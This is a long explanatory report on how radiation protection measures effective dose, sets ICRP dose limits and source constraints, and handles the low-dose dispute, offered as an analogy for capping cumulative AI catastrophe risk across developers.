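# Radiation dose limits and source constraints as a model for capping cumulative AI risk

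## How radiation dose and its risk are counted

Radiation protection is the science, rules and practice of limiting the harm ionising radiation does to people. Ionising radiation, such as X-rays or the particles that radioactive atoms give off, can damage living cells, and one person may be exposed to it from several sources. Someone may live near a nuclear power station, drink from a river into which a hospital discharges traces of radioactive material, and walk past a factory that uses radioactive gauges. Even if a regulator has found each source acceptable on its own, the person receives the dose from all of them. AI poses a similar problem. Many companies develop and deploy advanced systems, and each may hold its own chance of causing a catastrophe to a level that looks tolerable, but everyone else is exposed to the combined risk. Radiation regulators have worked on their version of the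 problem for decades. They cap the dose one person may receive from all regulated sources together and set a smaller figure for each single source.

Both tiers depend on adding up different kinds of exposure. Before anyone can cap the total, swallowed radioactive dust and a beam of X-rays must be measured in the same unit, and that unit must track harm. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) designed the method in use today and set out its current form in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, known as Publication 103.

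### Tissue damage and cancer

A high dose of radiation kills or disables so many cells in an organ that the organ stops working properly. Doctors can detect such damage, which includes skin burns, only above a threshold dose, because tissue can bear the loss of some cells. Beyond the threshold, the injury gets worse as the dose rises. The ICRP judges that no tissue suffers a clinically relevant loss of function at doses up to about 100 milligray (the gray measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue). A regulator can therefore rule out tissue damage by keeping everyone under the thresholds.

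Radiation can leave a cell alive but mutated, and years later that cell may give rise to a tumour. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Effects of this kind are called stochastic, meaning that they occur at random. The ICRP also classes heritable disease as stochastic, based on experiments, although nobody has found direct evidence that radiation causes it in humans. A regulator who assumes that even a small dose carries some chance of cancer can only promise to keep that chance low.

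### Effective dose

Effective dose is a measure of exposure built with cancer risk in mind. ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, a collection of passages from Publication 103, gives the definitions. They start from absorbed dose, the energy deposited in an organ divided by the organ's mass. Some types of radiation do more damage per unit of energy than others, so specialists multiply the absorbed dose from each type by a weighting factor and add the results. This gives the organ's equivalent dose, H. Organs also differ in how much they contribute to the overall harm, and each has a tissue weighting factor, w, that reflects its share. Effective dose, E, is the weighted sum over all the organs:

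E = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + … + wₙHₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv). Everyday doses are far smaller than one sievert, so most figures are given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. American regulators still use the rem, which is one hundredth of a sievert. Because the organ weights add up to one, an even dose of 1 mSv to every organ is an effective dose of 1 mSv. If one organ with a weight of 0.1 (a round number for illustration) receives 10 mSv and the rest of the body receives nothing, the effective dose is also 1 mSv, and regulators treat the two exposures as equal.

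Radioactive material that people swallow or breathe in can keep irradiating them from inside for decades. The yearly dose total therefore combines the dose from outside the body in that year with all the dose that the year's intake will deliver over the next 50 years for an adult, or up to the age of 70 for a child (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*).

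Specialists calculate effective dose for a Reference Person, an average of male and female anatomical models, and not for a real individual. For regulatory purposes, the ICRP fixes the models and their parameters by convention and treats them as free of uncertainty, though it acknowledges considerable uncertainty in the underlying science. An operator and an inspector who start from the same measurements should therefore arrive at the same number. That number is not an accurate measure of any one person's risk, because lifetime cancer risk varies with age at exposure, with sex and between populations. A girl of five and a man of sixty with the same effective dose do not run the same risk. Harrison and colleagues call effective dose "an approximate indicator of possible risk" and recommend a separate calculation from organ doses for an individual patient or worker.

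### From dose to risk

The ICRP converts dose into risk using a nominal risk coefficient, averaged over both sexes, all ages and several populations. Its summary figure is around 5% per sievert. The coefficient measures what the ICRP calls detriment, the total risk of cancer and heritable disease adjusted for severity, so it is close to the probability of dying from radiation but not identical to it.

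A dose of 1 mSv carries a risk of 0.001 Sv × 0.05 per Sv = 0.00005, or about 5 in 100,000 (own calculation). Ten sources that each give the same person 0.1 mSv carry the same total risk.

Much of the evidence behind the coefficient comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945. The ICRP used data covering 47 years of cancer deaths among them. The survivors received their doses almost at once, and the effect on cancer risk is clearest at higher doses, whereas workers and neighbours of a plant receive small doses over years. The ICRP judges from human, animal and cell data that such exposure does less harm per unit of dose. It therefore divides the risk by two for solid cancers, but this divisor is a judgement, and a different choice would change the coefficient.

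### Why proportionality matters

The coefficient is a single number because the ICRP assumes that, below about 100 mSv, each extra unit of dose adds the same probability of cancer, however small the dose (the linear no-threshold model).

Regulators can treat sources separately because risk is assumed to be proportional to dose. If k is the risk coefficient, and one plant gives a person dose a while another gives dose b, the risk from both is k(a + b), which equals ka + kb. The first plant is responsible for ka whatever dose the second gives. In paragraph 170 of Publication 103, the ICRP states that this assumed proportionality makes it possible to deal separately with different parts of the network of exposures. In paragraph 197, it states that the effect of one source's contribution does not depend on the doses from the others, so a regulator can usually treat each source on its own, provided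 the person's doses stay well below the thresholds for tissue damage.

Other dose-response curves would not allow this. Suppose that cancer risk began only at 100 mSv and that four plants each gave the same person 30 mSv. Any three plants together would add no risk, but all four would. An inspector could not judge one plant without knowing how much the other three released. Or suppose that risk grew with the square of the dose. Two plants giving equal doses would together produce four times the risk of one, and half of that total could not be attributed to either plant alone. Anyone who wants to divide an AI risk among developers will need a similar property or a substitute for it.

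Handling regulated sources separately depends more on the straight line than on the missing threshold. Everyone already receives a background dose from soil, rocks and cosmic rays, and regulated sources add to it. They can be handled separately if the slope is constant between that background dose and the total dose. The shape of the curve near zero matters much less, because nobody's dose is that low.

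The ICRP also advises against using the model to add up harm from very small doses across large populations, because the uncertainty at such doses is too large for the answer to mean anything. For example, if a billion people each received a thousandth of a millisievert, the model would give 50 cases of serious harm (own calculation). The ICRP supports the model as a prudent basis for managing risk, but is much more reluctant to use it to predict deaths.

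### The dispute over low doses

Critics have attacked the model for years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, to reconsider its reliance on the model. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order described the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

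Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) sets out the critics' case, drawing on a July 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory's researchers reviewed studies of exposed populations and concluded that these generally found no statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. They also cite cells' ability to repair radiation damage, and infer that harm usually appears only above some threshold.

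The first argument is weak because a straight-line increase in risk would be just as hard to see at those doses. David Brenner, who directs Columbia University's Center for Radiological Research, explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that researchers are looking for a very small increase on top of a very large background, since about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, the rule the agency proposed in July 2026 in response to the president's order. To detect an extra 5 deaths per 100,000 against that background, a study would need about a billion people who had received 1 mSv and another billion who had not. At 100 mSv it would need about 100,000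 in each group. These group sizes are this report's own rough calculation, which assumes a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power and treats the coefficient as extra cancer deaths. The two groups would also have to match in smoking, diet and general health. The lack of significant findings at low doses is therefore only weak evidence for a threshold. It isn't evidence for the straight line either, and the ICRP itself thinks that model is unlikely to be proved unambiguously.

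The argument from repair is stronger, because nobody disputes that cells repair themselves. But a threshold would exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no harm. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought both unlikely in 2012. In its proposal, the NRC repeats their reasoning that the body's later defences against tumours are efficient, but cancers do get past them. The agency also relies on a 2020 review of low-dose studies for its view that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv, a tenth of the dose below which the Idaho researchers found no significant effects. Both findings can be true, since a study can fail to detect a risk that exists.

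Scientific bodies have disagreed about the linear model. The French Academies argued for a practical threshold in 2005, but the ICRP considered their view and kept the model. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions from people who held that low doses are good for health. The NRC cited support for the model from bodies including the US National Academy of Sciences and the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*.

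In its 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the linear model because, it says, no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" exists. It considered basing its cancer rules on a fixed safe level but found that the science does not support one. The proposal would use the linear model only as a "partial basis" for the rules, put less emphasis on the absence of a threshold, and delete the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The agency published the proposal on 15 July and took comments until 31 August, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The proposal is not final, but Texas Public Radio reports that it could take effect early in 2027.

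The agency kept the model despite a presidential invitation to drop it, which lends the model some support, but its stated reason falls well short of endorsing the underlying biology. That may be enough for adding up doses, because regulators need a rule that everyone accepts and that is unlikely to understate the harm by much, and the linear model is still the only candidate with wide support.

### The ICRP, the law and the three principles

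The ICRP has no legal power. It is a registered charity, created by the International Congress of Radiology in 1928, and has a main commission of twelve members and a chairman, with expert committees below it. International bodies write its advice into common standards, chiefly the International Basic Safety Standards, led by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the European Union writes it into directives. National regulators then make the rules that hospitals and power stations must obey. The ICRP says that virtually all international standards and national regulations on radiation protection are based on its recommendations.

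The last stage can be slow and selective. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted most of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations in 1991, but declined to adopt the lower limit for workers that the ICRP was proposing by then. In 2008 its staff recommended aligning with Publication 103, but the agency abandoned the attempt in 2016. American plants therefore use an older version of the ICRP's method.

Publication 103 rests on three principles, two of which, justification and optimisation, apply to sources. Justification requires that any decision that changes people's exposure do more good than harm. Governments usually make this judgement, since the benefits of a power station or a scanner go far beyond radiation. The ICRP requires only a net benefit, not the best of all alternatives. Optimisation requires keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses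 as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The cheapest large reductions come first, and at some point a further reduction costs more than it is worth.

Dose limits, by contrast, apply to people. The total dose a person receives from all regulated sources in planned use must stay below a set figure, with an exception for patients, whose treatment may require high doses. Limits are needed because the other two principles, justification and optimisation, do not cap a person's total dose when applied to one plant at a time. A government may justify a plant by its benefit to society as a whole, and the ICRP accepts that the plant need not benefit each individual. The operator may then reduce doses as far as is reasonable and still leave a few neighbours with most of the remaining dose. If a second plant, equally well justified and run, is built on the other side of the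 same village, those neighbours receive doses from both.

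## The limit on one person's total dose

The ICRP recommends that the neighbours of those two plants, as members of the public, receive no more than 1 mSv a year from both plants and all other regulated sources combined. In special circumstances a regulator may allow more in a single year, provided the five-year average stays within 1 mSv a year. Workers may receive up to 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. A worker who receives 50 mSv in the first year of a five-year period has 50 mSv left for the other four.

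These limits apply to effective dose, so they control the risk of cancer. They don't reliably protect every organ from tissue damage. Skin has a weight of only 0.01 in the sum, so a worker could take 2,000 mSv to the skin, and nothing elsewhere, without exceeding an effective dose of 20 mSv (own calculation). The ICRP therefore sets separate yearly limits on equivalent dose to the most vulnerable parts. Publication 103 gives these figures:

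| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Lens of the eye | 150 mSv | 15 mSv |
| Skin | 500 mSv | 50 mSv |
| Hands and feet | 500 mSv | none |

*Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009) cited studies of Chernobyl clean-up workers and atomic bomb survivors suggesting that the lens of the eye is more sensitive to radiation than the ICRP had assumed. In 2011 the ICRP cut the workers' limit for the lens to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years. The linear model has no threshold for cancer, so the ICRP had to set the limit on effective dose another way.

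### How the public limit fell to 1 mSv

In the 1950s the ICRP set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers'. By 1958 that meant 5 mSv a year for people living near a nuclear site. The factor of ten did not come from a measurement. The public's limit was lower because the public includes children, and because its members have not chosen the exposure, are not selected or monitored, and already face the risks of their own jobs. Fear of hereditary damage led to a second cap, which limited the average dose to the whole population to 50 mSv over 30 years, excluding natural background and medicine. No single type of exposure was supposed to take a disproportionate share of that total, which is an early version of dividing a total among sources.

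Publication 26, in 1977, was the first set of ICRP recommendations to quantify the cancer risk from radiation. It put the risk of fatal cancer at 1% per sievert, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). The ICRP could then compare radiation with other dangers. For workers, it used the comparison of industries with good safety records, where accidents killed no more than about one worker in 10,000 each year. It judged that members of the public would probably accept a yearly risk of death between one in a million and one in 100,000. At 1% per sievert, the top of that range corresponds to 1 mSv a year. The ICRP nonetheless kept 5 mSv as the public limit for any one year, because it expected people's actual doses to average much less. In 1985 it made 1 mSv the main limit and allowed 5 mSv only in occasional years. Publication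 60, the *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), then set the limits on effective dose that apply today.

By 1990 the estimated risk of fatal cancer had risen fivefold, to 5% per sievert. In 1977 the ICRP had assumed that radiation adds the same number of cancers regardless of how many would occur anyway. During the 1980s more solid tumours appeared among atomic bomb survivors, in a pattern that fitted a model in which radiation raises the natural cancer rate by a percentage. Because natural cancer rates climb steeply with age, the new model predicted many more deaths in later life.

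The ICRP did not lower its dose limits in proportion to the rise in risk estimates. A dose of 1 mSv carried a risk of 1 in 100,000 by the 1977 estimate and 5 in 100,000 by the 1990 one. To stay within the range of risk it thought acceptable in 1977, the ICRP would have had to cut the public limit to 0.2 mSv. For workers, the old limit of 50 mSv a year meant a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000 by the 1977 estimate. The 1990 estimate for workers was 4% per sievert, so the new limit of 20 mSv a year meant a yearly risk of 8 in 10,000 (own calculations), which was higher than the risk the ICRP had accepted under the looser limit.

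The limits again stayed the same when the estimates later fell. Cooper and colleagues show that the ICRP's broader coefficient, which includes heritable and non-fatal harm, dropped from 7.3% to 5.7% per sievert between 1990 and 2007, but the ICRP considered the change to be of no practical significance. The ICRP takes the estimates into account when setting limits, but does not tie the limits to a fixed level of acceptable risk.

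### The judgement behind the 1990 figures

In Publication 60, the ICRP stopped relying on a single comparison with other risks. *Analysis of the Criteria Used by the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Schieber, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) reviews its reasoning for each number. The aim, as quoted there, was to find the dose "above which the consequences for the individual would be widely regarded as unacceptable". By that definition, a dose just under the limit is barely tolerable, and the operator still has to reduce it as far as is reasonable.

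The ICRP calls its approach "multi-attribute" because it used several measures to describe the consequences of exposure. It calculated the lifetime probability that radiation would kill the person, the years lost if it did, and the loss of life expectancy from the two combined. It also calculated how the risk of death is spread over the years and how much radiation raises the chance of dying at each age. It included non-fatal cancers and hereditary effects, weighted by their severity. A single probability of death would have left out some of this information, including when death is likely to occur. Radiation-induced cancer usually kills late in life, whereas a fall from scaffolding may kill someone at 25, and people may reasonably regard the fall as worse even if both deaths are equally likely.

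The ICRP considered a worker who received the old limit of 50 mSv every year of a 48-year career, a total of 2.4 Sv. That person would have a more than 8% chance of dying from the exposure and would lose 1.1 years of life expectancy. The ICRP thought many people would find this clearly too high, and it concluded that a career total should not exceed about 1 Sv. At 20 mSv a year, the total over 48 years is 0.96 Sv (own calculation). The ICRP decided against a formal lifetime limit because it expected one to be difficult to apply, and it chose five-year averaging to give employers some flexibility. In 1997 it added that a regulator that didn't need this flexibility could set a limit of 20 mSv for each year.

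The choice of 1 Sv is the weakest part of this argument. At 4% per sievert, it means a lifetime risk of death of about 4%, and none of the ICRP's measures changes sharply between, say, 3% and 5%. The measures show the harm to a worker at each level, but someone still had to decide how much harm was too much.

For the public, the ICRP combined the same kind of judgement with a comparison to natural radiation. Natural sources other than radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, give a person about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that at high altitudes and over some kinds of rock. A member of the public at the limit therefore receives about as much extra radiation as someone who moves from an average place to one of these, and few people would consider that move dangerous. The ICRP claimed only that a dose that is small compared with natural background changes a person's overall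 radiation risk little, and it acknowledged that this does not justify the dose.

Even this modest claim depends on which background dose one uses. *Natural radiation sources, including some lessons for nuclear waste management* (Métivier, 2002) reports that the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation puts the average dose from all natural sources at 2.4 mSv a year, including 1.3 mSv from radon. The ICRP excluded radon because it varies so much from place to place. If it had included radon, the average and the variation would have been larger, and the same reasoning could have supported a higher limit. People may also accept less radiation from a power station than from the soil, because the station's owner can reduce what it releases.

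The ICRP still considered the risks that people tolerate elsewhere. In 1992 guidance on volunteers in medical research, which Schieber and colleagues also quote, it wrote that people tend to dismiss a risk of one in a million, worry about risks between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 but accept them for many kinds of benefit, and see a risk of one in 1,000 as close to unacceptable if it is repeated. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the public limit of 1 mSv falls in the middle group, and 20 mSv every year gives a worker a yearly risk of one in 1,000 (own calculation). A limit defined as the edge of the unacceptable should fall at about that level, but the match is weak confirmation because the same organisation drew up both sets of numbers within two years.

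Some parts of the derivation are scientific, and new evidence could overturn them: the cancer rates among bomb survivors, the projection of those rates into old age, and the natural dose in different places. Surveys could also settle whether people in fact put up with a given risk. But no measurement can determine whether they should have to, how to weigh a death at 75 against one at 40, whether natural variation is a fair yardstick for artificial doses, or how much risk a government may impose on people who gain nothing from it.

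The ICRP states that the limits include societal judgements and that these may differ between countries, though it would prefer countries to express their differences through the constraints on single sources. An expert group whose conclusions appeared in Nuclear Engineering International similarly wanted the numbers to be based on international agreement, social judgement and the public's acceptance of other risks. It also found a consensus that regulators need numerical benchmarks of some kind.

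Circumstance has also affected the limits. American rules still allow a worker 50 mSv every year, although the evidence on cancer was the same in the United States as in Europe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explains that in 1990 the United States had just finished a long revision of its regulations and did not want to reopen them.

### What the total leaves out

The ICRP's dose limit applies to a person's total dose from regulated sources in planned use, apart from the medical exposure of patients. Although people often describe it as a cap on radiation from "all sources", the total also excludes natural background, emergencies, and sources that regulators have exempted as trivial.

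These exclusions cover nearly all of an average person's dose. On top of the 2.4 mSv from nature, medical diagnosis adds a worldwide average of 0.6 mSv a year, according to ICRPaedia's *Sources of Radiation Exposure*. Work, industry, accidents and fallout from old weapons tests together add only about 0.01 mSv, so the limits govern at most about 0.3% of the average dose (own calculation). Americans receive more, 6.2 mSv a year, but the NRC's *Dose (radiation)* likewise attributes nearly all of it to natural sources (about 50%) and medicine (about 48%).

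One practical reason to leave out natural background is that the average person already receives more than twice the public limit from it, so a 1 mSv cap on all exposure would be impossible to meet. A better reason is that, under the linear model, a regulator can cap what a plant adds without knowing each neighbour's background dose. The ICRP also argues that a large natural dose does not justify neglecting smaller artificial doses, because these are easier to control.

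The ICRP gives more weight here to whether exposure can be controlled than to whether its source is natural. It treats aircrew's exposure to cosmic radiation as occupational because an airline can manage their flying hours and routes. It does not treat frequent flyers' exposure the same way, although they are exposed to the same radiation in the same aircraft.

Patients are exempt from the limits for a different reason. A cap might stop a doctor from ordering a scan or a course of radiotherapy that the patient needs, and so do more harm than good. Unlike the neighbour of a power station, the patient gets both the benefit and the risk, so a doctor can weigh the two for the same person. The ICRP also relaxes the public limit for informed relatives and friends who care for patients treated with radioactive drugs.

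In an emergency, the limits do not apply to informed volunteers who are saving lives or trying to prevent a catastrophe. For other urgent work after an accident, Publication 60 gave a ceiling of about 500 mSv, but Schieber and colleagues found no explanation for that figure in the text. Once the urgent phase is over, the ordinary limits for workers apply to the people who clean up.

The last exclusion is harder to defend on biological grounds. In paragraph 171 of Publication 103, the ICRP recommends that regulators not add a person's doses across the categories of worker, patient and member of the public. A woman who works at a nuclear plant and lives beside it could receive 20 mSv at work and 1 mSv at home, 21 mSv in all, without breaching either limit. Her cells respond to both doses in the same way. The ICRP presents the separation as a simplification, and it sacrifices little protection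 in this case because the dose at home adds only a twentieth to the dose at work. The two doses also occur under different conditions. She chose the job and was trained for it, and her employer may monitor her dose, but none of that applies to her dose at home. If she becomes pregnant and tells her employer, the ICRP counts the fetus as a member of the public, and her employer must keep its additional dose to about 1 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy.

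"All sources" is therefore inaccurate, and even "all regulated sources" is true only within one category of exposure. An ICRP consultation draft of the 2007 recommendations described the limit more exactly, as covering all sources "within a class of exposure, in normal situations only". In practice, the public limit caps the risk someone faces from other people's planned activities, excluding that person's own job and medical care. This is much less than a person's total risk from radiation, but it is the part that regulators can hold somebody responsible for.

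### Adding up one person's doses

Even this narrower total is difficult to measure. In paragraph 201, the ICRP acknowledges that regulators can rarely assess a person's whole exposure from the sources that count toward the limit, so they must compare an approximation with it. This is hardest for the public, because hardly anyone wears a radiation badge at home and a dose of a few hundredths of a millisievert from a nearby plant is tiny compared with the variation in natural background radiation from one street to the next. A person's dose also depends heavily on what they eat and where they spend their time.

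The limit is easier to apply to workers because their managers know enough to identify the relevant sources and have the power to control them. Workers who enter the most strictly controlled areas usually have their doses monitored individually, so an employer can add up the readings and move someone to other duties before the total gets too high.

Monitoring doses at each site is not enough when a worker moves between sites. Suppose a contract welder repairs pipes at three power stations in one year and receives 8 mSv at the first, 7 mSv at the second and 6 mSv at the third. Each operator records a dose well under 20 mSv, and none can tell from its own readings that the welder has received 21 mSv in total. The five-year average makes this harder, because a new employer also needs to know about doses from years before the job began.

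The ICRP asks employers and site operators to exchange information in such cases. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere in Europe went further and gave each contractor a personal record, which in Britain is a radiation passbook. The passbook goes with the worker from site to site. Before a job, the operator can check the worker's dose so far and decide whether it leaves enough room under the limit. Afterwards, the operator enters an estimate of the dose received there. An approved dosimetry service keeps the formal record, based on readings from the worker's badge. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists both passbooks and approved dosimetry services among the requirements that did not come from the ICRP. The ICRP had supplied the limit, but regulators had to work out how to track a person whose dose came from several employers.

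## The constraint on a single source

A radiation passbook shows how much of the dose limit a worker has already used, but people living near three power stations have no such record, and by the time anyone adds up their doses, the stations are already running. Regulators therefore also act earlier, while an operator is still planning a source. The regulator or the operator sets a dose constraint, which caps the dose from that source alone at a level below the dose limit, and the operator rules out any design that would exceed it. In Publication 103, the ICRP gives this source-by-source approach "primary importance" because acting on a source can protect everyone around it.

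### How a constraint works

The ICRP's dose constraint (paragraphs 230 to 233) applies to the dose that the operator of a planned source predicts people will receive. For the public, the operator estimates the dose to a representative person, a real or hypothetical individual whose habits are typical of the few people most exposed. If the predicted dose is above the constraint, the protection is probably not as good as it reasonably could be, and the operator must almost always act. The constraint is always lower than the dose limit, and it does not apply to patients. For exposures that may never happen, such as those from accidents, the ICRP recommends a risk constraint, which caps a probability.

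Suppose a company wants to build a plant and its engineers offer four designs. The figures below are invented, except for the value of avoiding a dose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission values a cut of 1 mSv in one person's dose at about $520, in 2014 dollars. It gets this figure by multiplying the value society places on preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer from the dose. "Cost plus harm" is the extra cost of the design plus the value of the dose all the neighbours receive (own calculations).

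| Design | Yearly dose to each neighbour | Extra yearly cost | Cost plus harm, 2,000 neighbours | Cost plus harm, 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 mSv | none | $520,000 | $5,200 |
| B | 0.2 mSv | $100,000 | $308,000 | $102,080 |
| C | 0.05 mSv | $200,000 | $252,000 | $200,520 |
| D | 0.02 mSv | $500,000 | $520,800 | $500,208 |

The regulator first sets the constraint, here 0.3 mSv a year. The company then discards design A, because its dose of 0.5 mSv exceeds the constraint even though it is only half the public limit, and compares the other three. If the plant has 2,000 neighbours, design C is best because its cost and harm together are lowest. Design D would reduce the dose further, but the company would pay an extra $300,000 a year for a reduction worth about $31,000. The ICRP stresses that optimisation does not mean choosing the lowest dose. Design B also meets the constraint,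 but the constraint is not a target, so the company should still choose C over B.

The company builds design C. Some years later, monitoring shows that a few neighbours receive 0.35 mSv because they have started eating fish from the river downstream of the plant's outlet. According to the ICRP, it must then be settled whether the protection was optimised, whether the constraint was the right one, and whether further steps to reduce the dose would be appropriate. The company might have to install better filters. The regulator might also conclude that the constraint was too low for this kind of plant and raise it, which would be harder to do with a dose limit. The neighbours remain within the public limit unless other regulated sources give them more than 0.65 mSv.

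### Fairness and room for other sources

With 2,000 neighbours, the constraint does not change the result, because a comparison of costs and harms would have ruled out design A anyway. With only 20 neighbours, the total harm is so small that design A has the lowest cost plus harm, and a company that looked only at that total would build it. Each neighbour would receive 0.5 mSv a year so that the company and its customers could save money. The constraint rules out design A, so the company builds design B. Its cost plus harm is about $97,000 a year higher, which is the price of not concentrating the dose on a few people.

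The ICRP introduced the dose constraint in 1990 because optimisation can leave one person much worse off than another. Most methods of optimisation weigh benefits and harms to society as a whole, but the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed, as the ICRP explained in 1990 and repeated in paragraph 232 of Publication 103. The ICRP had previously called such restrictions "upper bounds". In 1990 it renamed them and made them part of optimisation, so that designers would apply them while comparing options and not as a separate check at the end.

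A constraint also leaves room under the limit for other sources. If every plant in a district keeps to 0.3 mSv, someone who lives near three of them receives at most 0.9 mSv. Three plants of design A would give the same person 1.5 mSv. But even with the constraint, a fourth plant at 0.3 mSv would bring the total to 1.2 mSv, which is over the limit. The ICRP acknowledges the objection that restricting single sources may not protect people enough where there are many sources. It replies that one source will generally dominate a person's dose, and that a well-chosen constraint on that source gives adequate protection. Whether one source dominates depends on where people live and what reaches them, so a regulator has to check that this presumption holds.

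Fairness and leaving room for other sources can require different constraints. Fairness to a plant's 20 neighbours depends on how their dose compares with other people's and on what they get in return, and it would matter even if the country had no other plants. The room needed for other sources depends on how many plants may affect the same person. A constraint of 0.5 mSv might be fair to the neighbours of an isolated plant but too high for a district where a third plant is likely.

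### The three bands

The ICRP sorts the possible dose figures for a source constraint into three bands, according to who benefits from the exposure and how easily anyone can control it. The bands also cover emergencies and existing exposures, such as radon in homes, where people may already be receiving more than the chosen figure. In those situations, the ICRP calls the figure a "reference level".

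| Dose in a year | People concerned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv or less | Those who gain little or nothing directly from a source that benefits society | Neighbours of a planned plant |
| More than 1 mSv, up to 20 mSv | Those who benefit from the situation, though not necessarily from the radiation | Workers, people caring for patients treated with radioactive drugs, residents of homes with radon |
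| More than 20 mSv, up to 100 mSv | Those exposed to a source that nobody can control, or whose doses nobody can reduce without disproportionate disruption | The public after a radiological accident |

In an emergency, people may receive the dose all at once, and the figure then applies to the whole of it.

People who gain nothing directly from the source get the strictest constraint. In this lowest band, the ICRP expects the public to receive general information and expects periodic checks on how radiation reaches them, but nobody trains them or measures their individual doses. Workers in the middle band are trained and have their doses assessed. The resident of a house with radon is also in the middle band, because they benefit from living in the house, though not from the radon itself.

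The ICRP sets the top of the highest band at 100 mSv because, above that dose, tissue damage becomes more likely and the risk of cancer is significant. It would accept a higher dose only if the exposure were unavoidable or occurred during the kind of emergency work that it also exempts from the dose limits.

A regulator first selects a dose band by considering the nature of the exposure, who benefits and how practicable it would be to reduce the dose. The regulator then chooses a constraint within that band, taking account of national preferences, international guidance and good practice elsewhere. For people living near a plant, the band restricts this choice very little. The lowest band extends up to 1 mSv, which is also the public limit, and the constraint must be below that limit. A constraint of 0.9 mSv would therefore be allowed, but it would leave almost no room for a second source.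 The room left for other sources depends on the figure each country chooses.

### Why a constraint is not a legal limit

In paragraph 233, the ICRP warns against treating dose constraints as "prescriptive regulatory limits". One reason is that a constraint applies to predicted doses, since a decision about design can change only future exposure. If people later receive more than the constraint, the prediction was wrong, but the operator may not be at fault. Another reason is that not all technologies can meet a low constraint. The ICRP regards this as normal and wants regulators to be free to choose different figures. A single legal figure would be too lax for the cleaner technologies or unattainable for the others.

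The ICRP also points out that a constraint does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones. The same is true of a limit, because under the linear model the risk does not jump there either.

Other parts of the same text make a constraint sound much like a limit. Paragraph 230 calls it a "basic level of protection" and requires planners to ensure that the source does not exceed it. At the design stage, a constraint and a limit have the same effect, since a design above either figure is unacceptable. They differ only once the plant is running, when a dose above the limit breaks the rules but a dose above the constraint leads to a review.

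This makes it easy for regulators to enforce a constraint too strictly or too loosely. Punishing every dose above the constraint gives operators a reason to ask for lenient constraints, which are no longer useful for ruling out poor designs. If a regulator treats the constraint as mere advice, operators can use up the part of the dose limit meant for other sources, and nobody may notice until the total dose approaches the limit. The ICRP's position is between these two, and it works only if the regulator takes the review seriously.

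### The 2005 draft

The ICRP had earlier proposed a stricter rule. Its consultation draft, *2005 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, called the constraint the "most fundamental level of protection". The draft described the restrictions on single sources as obligatory and said that not maintaining them should be regarded as a failure. The constraint would have applied in every situation, including accidents and existing exposures, while the dose limit would have applied only in normal situations.

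The ICRP also gave maximum constraints of 100, 20 and 1 mSv a year for different situations, and a minimum of 0.01 mSv for any constraint. It expected national constraints normally to be lower than these maximums, but probably not ten times lower. For the public, this suggests constraints between 0.1 and 1 mSv. A person could reach the public limit by living near ten sources at the bottom of that range, or one at the top (own calculation).

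The ICRP revised the draft before adopting the final text in March 2007, after eight years of discussion and two rounds of public consultation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency alone carried out four detailed assessments of draft texts and organised seven workshops. The ICRP kept the three maximums as the upper edges of the bands, but the table of bands has no minimum. It kept the term "dose constraint" for planned sources only and introduced "reference level" for emergencies and existing exposures. The draft had called the restrictions obligatory, but in the final text the ICRP warned against treating constraints as legal limits.

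The ICRP changed the constraint's legal force more than its importance. The final text still describes optimisation below a constraint or reference level as the most effective tool for protection in any situation. The ICRP is reviewing its recommendations again, but Publication 103 was still its latest full set in 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### What optimisation adds below the constraint

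If the constraint were the only rule, every operator could stop reducing doses just below it. Under the linear model, that would leave avoidable harm. In the example with 2,000 neighbours, design B meets the constraint, but design C would reduce each neighbour's dose by another 0.15 mSv a year. Over 40 years, that would prevent about 0.6 expected cases of serious harm (own calculation, at 5% per sievert).

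The ICRP describes optimisation as a cycle. The operator assesses the exposure, chooses a constraint, lists the ways of reducing the dose, picks the best and carries it out, then starts again as technology and circumstances change. The operator considers how large the dose is, how many people receive it and how unevenly it is spread among them. The ICRP does not set a dose at which this work should stop, because the best option depends on the situation and may be close to the constraint or far below it.

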